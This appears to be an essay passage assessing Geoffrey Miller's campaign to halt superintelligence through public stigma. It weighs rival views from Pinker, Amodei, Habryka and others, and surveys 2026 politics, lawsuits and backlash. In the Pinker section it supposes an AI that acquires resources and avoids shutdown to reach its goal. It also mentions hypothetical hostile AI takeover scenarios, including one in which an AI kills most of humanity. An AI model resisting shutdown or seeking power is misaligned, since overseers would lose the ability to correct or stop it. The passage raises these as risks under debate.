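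Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, set out the argument about deaths in full, although its author wanted AI to develop much more slowly. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced technology could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Anyone who thinks scientists might cure cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of a cure within years of the arrival of AI that can do those scientists' work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He is not an accelerationist, but he feels the urgency. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

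About 150,000 people die each day, so if AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to about 55 million deaths, or about 0.7% of the people now alive. Even on this very generous assumption, a one-year pause would save more of the people now alive than it let die if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Miller thinks sensible choices could lower the risk from 50% to 5%, which would justify waiting roughly 65 years. A pause of centuries makes sense only if future generations count too, as they do for him.

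In March 2026, Miller argued in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases* that AI's success with language doesn't carry over to medicine, for two reasons. First, companies trained their models on billions of examples of text and images from the internet, but no comparable collection describes human bodies in molecular detail. He guessed that researchers have only 0.01% of the data they would need, and said that gathering the rest would require informed consent from millions of people. Second, companies improved their models with quick feedback from people who could look at the output, whereas the benefits and side effects of a treatment for aging may take decades to appear.

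Recent progress fits this distinction. As Alexander mentions, an OpenAI model has solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians can check a proof soon after receiving it, but finding out whether a drug adds 20 years to human life takes much longer.

One commenter thought an ASI could generate its own data by running trillions of experiments on tissue samples, testing treatments on short-lived animals and simulating the body at the atomic level. Miller called this wildly speculative, and expected the first several thousand patients given cancer-removing nanobots to die "in surprising and gruesome ways". The commenter still thought a quick cure plausible, but favored a pause before ASI because of the danger. Another commenter, Dylan, accepted that experiments might take time, but expected them to take a decade at most. He thought China would let an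 ASI collect the data even if Americans objected.

Miller makes a good case against a cure within a few years, but the accelerationists' argument doesn't require one that soon. If ASI would bring a cure 30 years sooner, an enormous number of people would still die because of the delay. Miller proposes spending the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that now go into ASI on longevity research instead, which he says would increase its funding at least 100-fold and probably succeed much sooner. The two problems he raises would slow that program as well, since more money would allow bigger studies but wouldn't make the people in them age faster. His exemption for narrow AI helps his case more, because medical researchers could keep using specialized systems during a pause and would lose only what ASI could have added to their work.

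### Replacement by machines

Some accelerationists don't regard human survival as the measure of success. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the movement's pseudonymous founders Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. AI successionists go further. In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" and thought humanity should give them every advantage, then bow out when it had nothing left to contribute. On this view, good parents don't hold back a child who surpasses them, and if thought and experience are what matter, it's hard to explain why they should require a biological body.

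In October 2026, Elon Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took Musk to mean that ASI should replace humans, though the post doesn't specify what would happen to them. Torres also reproduces a response under Miller's name, which begins "Sometimes the mask slips" and then describes the mask burning on a sacrificial bonfire. The response is entertaining invective, but it would hardly change a successionist's mind. Miller had already asked EA Forum readers for good critiques of e/acc in July 2023.

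Miller explained his own objection more carefully after the NatCon talk, when a reader asked whether he opposed transhumanism, the use of technology to go beyond human limits. He said he accepts regenerative medicine, genetic screening of embryos, and changes that make people a little healthier or smarter with each generation. He rejects the "radical replacement" of humans by ASIs to colonize the galaxy faster, and thinks too much of transhumanism has turned into contempt for people as they are.

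The line can't depend on speed alone, since a thousand generations of small changes could produce descendants very unlike us. A better reason for the line is that nobody has to die or lose power for a healthier child to be born, and each generation can judge the results before going on. Successionists also have to show that the machines would be conscious, because otherwise the galaxy would fill with activity that nobody experienced. But a successionist could accept these conditions and propose a slow, voluntary handover to machines known to be conscious. Miller hasn't clearly ruled that out, since he answered "maybe" when Shapira asked about handing over to a good AI after a long delay.

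### Pinker's argument from evolution

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, relies on evolution as much as Miller does but rejects the argument for doom. In remarks quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of the threat "unmoored from evolutionary biology". He argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is separate from the desire for power. In his view, the two go together in humans because our intelligence came from natural selection, which is a competition, but engineers design AI for their own purposes and don't need to give it a drive to dominate.

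Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected to Pinker's phrase about an "alpha-male lust for domination". The usual worry is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. An AI strongly committed to curing cancer would have reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, even without any desire to dominate. Pinker's evolutionary point refutes the claim that AI would have such a desire, but most people who fear ASI don't make that claim, and Miller's comparison with evolutionary transitions doesn't depend on it.

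The dispute resumed in autumn 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined, and in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) he stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous". Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) criticizes *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander coauthored. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030.

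Alexander quoted Pinker's more general argument that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that he needed only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. Pinker had doubted further progress several times since 2019, and each time the next models improved. Alexander wrote that progress will level off eventually, but that there is no good reason to expect it to do so just below human ability.

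Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, and Miller makes nearly the same one about longevity, that no amount of intelligence can replace decades of data about human bodies. If so, an ASI trying to defeat humanity would also have to act on incomplete knowledge. Miller can reply that killing is easier than curing, because a weapon doesn't need a long safety trial. That's true of a virus, but much less true of outwitting every government and army. He should probably expect a hostile ASI to make mistakes and need time, which would give people more chance to stop it.

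Pinker also calls numerical estimates of doom "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) quotes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The description fits Miller's 50%, but a decision about ASI doesn't need a precise figure. In the race game, the decision depends on whether the risk is above or below about 9%, and a person can have good reason to think it is above without knowing by how much. According to Robbins, both Pinker and Alexander want AI regulated and neither wants a ban, so Miller's position is much stricter than either of theirs.

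### Amodei's slower race

Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes the danger more seriously than Pinker does but still opposes a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. But he wants companies to slow down, and proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The law would also limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

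Anthropic has taken some small steps by itself. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Miller, who has centuries in mind, would presumably consider it too short.

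Amodei and Miller agree that the size of the risk depends on what people choose to do. Amodei thinks the right choices while building AI can make the risk "very small". Miller suspects that alignment is impossible, so he thinks the right choice is not to build AI. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that careful work will be enough but doesn't really argue for it. That criticism is fair, but Miller doesn't really argue for his suspicion either.

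Amodei's worry about authoritarian states matches the case in the game where the rival builds anyway. He sees some hope even then, since he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz summarizes him as saying that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. If inspectors could confirm that a laboratory was keeping to a 60-day wait, they could probably also confirm that it had stopped. A long halt would be harder to maintain politically, but Amodei's case against one depends mostly on his belief that AI can be made safe in the time a slowdown would provide.

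## Whether shaming AI developers would work, and with which allies

A halt that lasted for decades would need strong public support, and Miller thinks moral disgust could produce it. In a May 2023 essay for a contest on the chances of AGI by January 2043, he argued that forecasters usually asked how hard the remaining technical problems were and assumed that money and talent would keep arriving. He thought an angry public could cut off both. He took no side in the essay on whether that would be good, but by 2025 he was urging people to make it happen.

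### How stigma would reach the laboratories

Miller expected three main triggers for a public backlash against AI. The first was unemployment, perhaps starting with lawyers, accountants, programmers and other professionals with the education and free time to organize. The second was sex, because companies would sell products such as deepfake pornography and erotic chatbots modeled on a user's ex-lovers, which would offend both Christian conservatives and feminists. The third was violence by people who used AI to kill from a distance, for example by hacking self-driving cars. He thought the public would need little persuading that AI was evil, because people had grown up with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*.

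Disgust works by contagion, so Miller expected the stigma to spread to anyone who dealt with AI companies. He named four chokepoints: talent, funding, suppliers and law. Researchers would lose friends, partners and their parents' approval, and most would leave for fields like gaming or cybersecurity, because they are used to admiration and have no experience of being hated. Investors would sell shares in Microsoft or Google to avoid the stigma. Cloud providers, banks and even caterers would turn AI companies away. Governments would then pass laws that the public already believed in, and people would help enforce them by reporting AGI developers as they would report human traffickers.

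One of Miller's own observations suggests that stigma could backfire at the first chokepoint. He wrote that decades of attacks on fields such as intelligence research had left them full of unusually stubborn and disagreeable people. If stigma did the same to AI, the researchers who cared most about other people's opinions would leave first, and they may also be the most likely to object to reckless work. A reader named Micah warned that decisions about what to build would pass to people who are comfortable working in secret. Miller's plan could still succeed if so few researchers remained that the work nearly stopped, but a stigma too mild to do that might be worse than none.

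### Chemical weapons, cloning and behavior genetics

Miller's precedents include chemical weapons, which he says were fairly easy to ban once people had seen mustard gas in the First World War, and human cloning, which became taboo in the 1990s. He also cites his own area of psychology, where he says activists who objected to behavior genetics, intelligence research and evolutionary psychology deterred students and cut off funding. He told Shapira that there are very few jobs in his field worldwide.

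In each case, people had less to give up than they would with AI. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, but countries kept making and storing them, and a treaty against possession took effect only in 1997. Armies also had other weapons that worked better. Cloning had no large industry behind it and no customers who would miss it. Behavior genetics depended on universities and public grants, where academic opinion matters a lot, yet it survived well enough to produce the huge twin studies that Miller used against Shard Theory. His best evidence that stigma works is the campaign against fields like behavior genetics, which he thinks was unjust.

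AI already makes money, more than a billion people use it, and armies want it. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). Since the government penalized a company for seeking limits, it is unlikely to treat military AI as a taboo weapon like mustard gas.

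Micah suggested pornography as a closer comparison, since it has flourished for decades under a weak stigma. Miller replied that a handful of people can make porn with a few thousand dollars of equipment, while advanced AI takes far more money, skilled staff and computing power, so stigma could hinder it at more points. He is right about the difference, but AI companies can also use their wealth to pay people well to put up with disapproval. Micah thought only a taboo as strong as the one against incest would be enough.

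Another reader pointed to the enormous benefits AGI could bring. Miller called those benefits speculative and said the public would stop believing in them once AI became stigmatized. People might stop believing in a promised cure for aging, but it would be harder to make them doubt the benefits of a tool they already use every day at work.

### The appeal to conservatives

Miller spoke at NatCon in September 2025, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), he argued that AI safety advocates, who mostly lean left, were ignoring the people in power. About 1,200 people had registered for the conference, including many who worked for the administration.

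He told them that ASI would ruin five things: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. Many people find extinction too speculative to worry about, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said AI tutors would teach children the secular, leftist values of the San Francisco Bay Area. Machines would take every job, including any new ones, and families would depend on welfare that AI companies might not fund forever. Young people would prefer AI partners to human ones, and ASI would become a false god. He compared ASIs to immigrants who would multiply and never assimilate. Then he called for a worldwide campaign to ostracize their developers as "betrayers of our species" and "apostates to our faith".

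Later that day, Miller confronted Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, who had just compared technology founders to America's Founding Fathers. A report excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025) quotes Miller as saying that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". The conference was divided. UnHerd (2025) noted that Senator Josh Hawley attacked a "post-humanist agenda" in technology, while Sankar praised digital disruption.

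A LessWrong reader named Kaj had expected to like the talk because he agreed that conservatives were worth reaching. But he objected that Miller said AI should not be a partisan issue and then presented it as a liberal plot, which could lead liberals to support AI. Kaj also disputed that the big AI companies want people's closest relationships to be with AIs. He accepted that xAI's companion feature fit the description, and later added Meta, but said most leading companies trained their models to refuse sexual role-play.

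Miller answered that he was only choosing examples to suit his audience, and that he would talk to liberals about inequality. That is ordinary persuasion, and it explains why he chose work and marriage, but not why he called AI developers "our political enemies", a phrase that would be hard to take back in front of a liberal audience.

His religious language raises a similar problem. When Miller says "our faith", he claims to share Christians' beliefs, and listeners who learn that he doesn't may wonder what else he said for effect. An atheist can honestly tell Christians that their own beliefs give them reason to oppose ASI, without claiming to share those beliefs.

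Another reader, dr_s, doubted these allies would last. Many of the complaints at NatCon were about AI with left-wing opinions, and a company could satisfy those critics by building an equally dangerous AI with right-wing opinions. He also thought Trump's supporters would follow Trump if he changed his mind. Miller asked how many of them dr_s had talked to. Another participant said allies need to agree on only one thing, as America and the Soviet Union did in the Second World War.

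Trump's own position has since been hard to predict. In September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, Associated Press, September 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, Reuters, November 2026), but later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, November 2026).

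Some conservatives have reached Miller's conclusion for their own reasons. In July 2026 the political theorist Gregory Conti argued in Compact, a postliberal magazine, that people who distrust regulators can't consistently let AI advance and hope to regulate it later. He wanted to end the pursuit of superintelligence and limit chatbots that imitate people. Like Miller, he compared AI to mass immigration, but he complained that conservatives had been "muted" about AI.

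Others want conservatives to support AI. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, conservatives can support advanced AI*, rejected Conti's claim outright and described himself as a defender of growth, progress and abundance. The Dossier's *Dear Conservatives* warns that if conservatives write AI off, people who don't share their worldview will build it. Miller's listeners could also respond to his point about AI tutors by building conservative ones. He needs to persuade them that ASI itself is dangerous, whatever its politics, and his jokes about Bay Area liberals don't help.

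The alliance is also less useful than it was in 2025. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so Miller now needs support from the liberals he was willing to offend. Conservatives still have some influence because a strong AI law would normally need Trump's signature.

### Who deserves the blame

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the first priority should be an accurate public understanding of AI's risks, and that not everyone connected with the technology deserves blame. Miller asked what people were supposed to do with that understanding. He thought that waiting for the next election and hoping to outvote the industry's lobbyists would be too slow. Shame, he argued, could start to work at once, because it makes a job less prestigious even when critics can't reduce the salary.

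Habryka also favored shame, along with regulation and financial pressure, as long as it fell on people *responsible* for building AGI. Miller had said it should fall on everyone *associated* with AGI, which could include someone who works on self-driving cars or is trying to stop AGI. Writing as geoffreymiller, he largely agreed with Habryka and said that only those "trying to build a Sand God" needed to be highly stigmatized. But this exchange leaves out the hardest case, the safety researchers inside AI companies. Habryka's rule would require asking what each of them does, while Miller tends to consider them guilty too.

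In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter named Tsvi proposed telling developers that their work is evil, but not that they themselves are evil, because people can change jobs more easily than they can accept that they are bad. Miller answered that ten years of polite conversation had failed, and that companies were paying individuals to ignore their consciences. He wanted developers to face shame and ostracism first, then have a path to redemption if they exposed what their employers were doing.

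An alignment researcher at OpenAI joined that discussion and said the tactic would not work on him. He was willing to talk to people who disagreed with him, but not to those who compared AI workers to Nazis, as some in the thread had seemed to do. One man's reaction doesn't settle whether shaming works, and few people admit that shame affects them. But Miller hopes to turn people like him into whistleblowers, and this one was losing interest in the conversation.

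A commenter named Matrice suggested boycotting the companies instead. Most people don't know any AGI developers, and the developers' friends tend to share their enthusiasm, but almost everyone uses a search engine or a browser. Miller replied that hundreds of millions of people would not suddenly give up Gmail or Windows. Matrice pointed out that Miller had started by imagining a world where most people believed that ASI would probably kill them. If people that frightened wouldn't change their email provider, they seem unlikely to disown children who develop AGI. Miller conceded that boycotts might be a useful addition.

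### Violence and the dispute over tone

Miller rejects violence, and he argued in his 2023 essay that it almost always damages the cause it is meant to serve. In the comments, he said he wanted "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades but not enough for anyone to get hurt. The reader he was answering doubted that anyone could control stigma so precisely. In the essay itself, Miller imagined bodyguards and police finding AI researchers too disgusting to protect. He offered this as a prediction about stigma, but losing that protection would make researchers easier to attack.

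Habryka criticized Miller's tone in September 2025. He said Miller's posts on X broke enough norms of reasonable discussion that he didn't consider Miller a member of the LessWrong community in good standing. Miller replied that X is for influence and persuasion, and that he writes differently elsewhere. When Habryka called him "overly aggressive", Miller said those words described the man who had just shot the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Habryka had written his comment before hearing about the killing.

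Habryka had also accused Miller of calling for violence. He searched for posts, found none that clearly called for it, and apologized in case he was wrong. A reader who searched separately mostly found Miller arguing against violence. Another reader said Habryka was often insulting on X himself. Habryka answered that his swearing was much milder than Miller's calling someone a "sociopathic ghoul".

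Habryka's better argument was that Miller was inconsistent. He had found 2024 posts in which, as he read them, Miller treated calling someone an existential threat to democracy as incitement. By that standard, Miller's own language about AI companies would be incitement too. Habryka didn't think it was, and to be consistent, Miller would have to excuse both kinds of language.

Kirk's murder had no evident connection with AI, but two later incidents did. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay indoors after a threat that it linked to someone formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. These incidents make it harder to treat the risk of violence as hypothetical, and they give campaigners a reason to condemn violence as often as they condemn developers. They don't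 show that harsh posts cause attacks, and a person who sincerely expects extinction might turn violent even after reading a calm paper.

### The forecast and events since 2023

Miller was right that a backlash was coming. Compact describes American attitudes toward AI in recent polls as ranging mostly from ambivalence to horror. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, November 2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills blamed on data centers. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026), AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, but the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well.

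Much of this anger could be satisfied without stopping AGI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* predicts that the backlash will grow unless governments share AI's gains through retraining, income support and taxes, which suggests that these measures could also calm it. The sexual trigger Miller identifies has already led to a narrow remedy, an EU ban on apps that make fake nude images. The ban began to apply in December 2026 (*AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, European Commission, December 2026) and does not restrict AGI development.

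Legal pressure has increased more than pressure at the other three chokepoints. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had already done, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). In November, several nonprofits asked a court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' warnings about the risk to humanity (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November 2026). The nonprofits' suit comes closest to what Miller wants, but filing it has not stopped development.

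Employees of AI companies are voicing unease more than they are quitting. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), several Anthropic employees said publicly in September that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Miller expected people who believed this to leave in shame, but these employees spoke out while still in their jobs, which may do more for regulation than for a boycott of the profession.

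The closest thing to a shaming campaign came in November, when the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included Steven Pinker (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, November 2026). People who disagree about extinction risk could sign because the statement criticized one company's conduct and didn't require them to regard its staff as evil.

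AI developers can now raise money more easily, and their suppliers have mostly kept supplying them. Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that data-center construction is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history. Local opposition to data centers could restrict land and power, but those campaigns are often about utility bills. American disgust would also have little effect on Huawei, whose chips already run some of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's models.

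AI progress has meanwhile sped up. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), it calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But these figures come from one company, progress might have been faster still without the backlash, and Miller's forecast runs to 2043.

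Time matters more for Miller's strategy than for most, because he expected much of the anger to come from unemployment, probably not until 5 to 20 years after 2023. A reader of the essay worried that people would realize AGI was going to replace them at work only shortly before it could. By then, workers would have lost much of their power to stop it.
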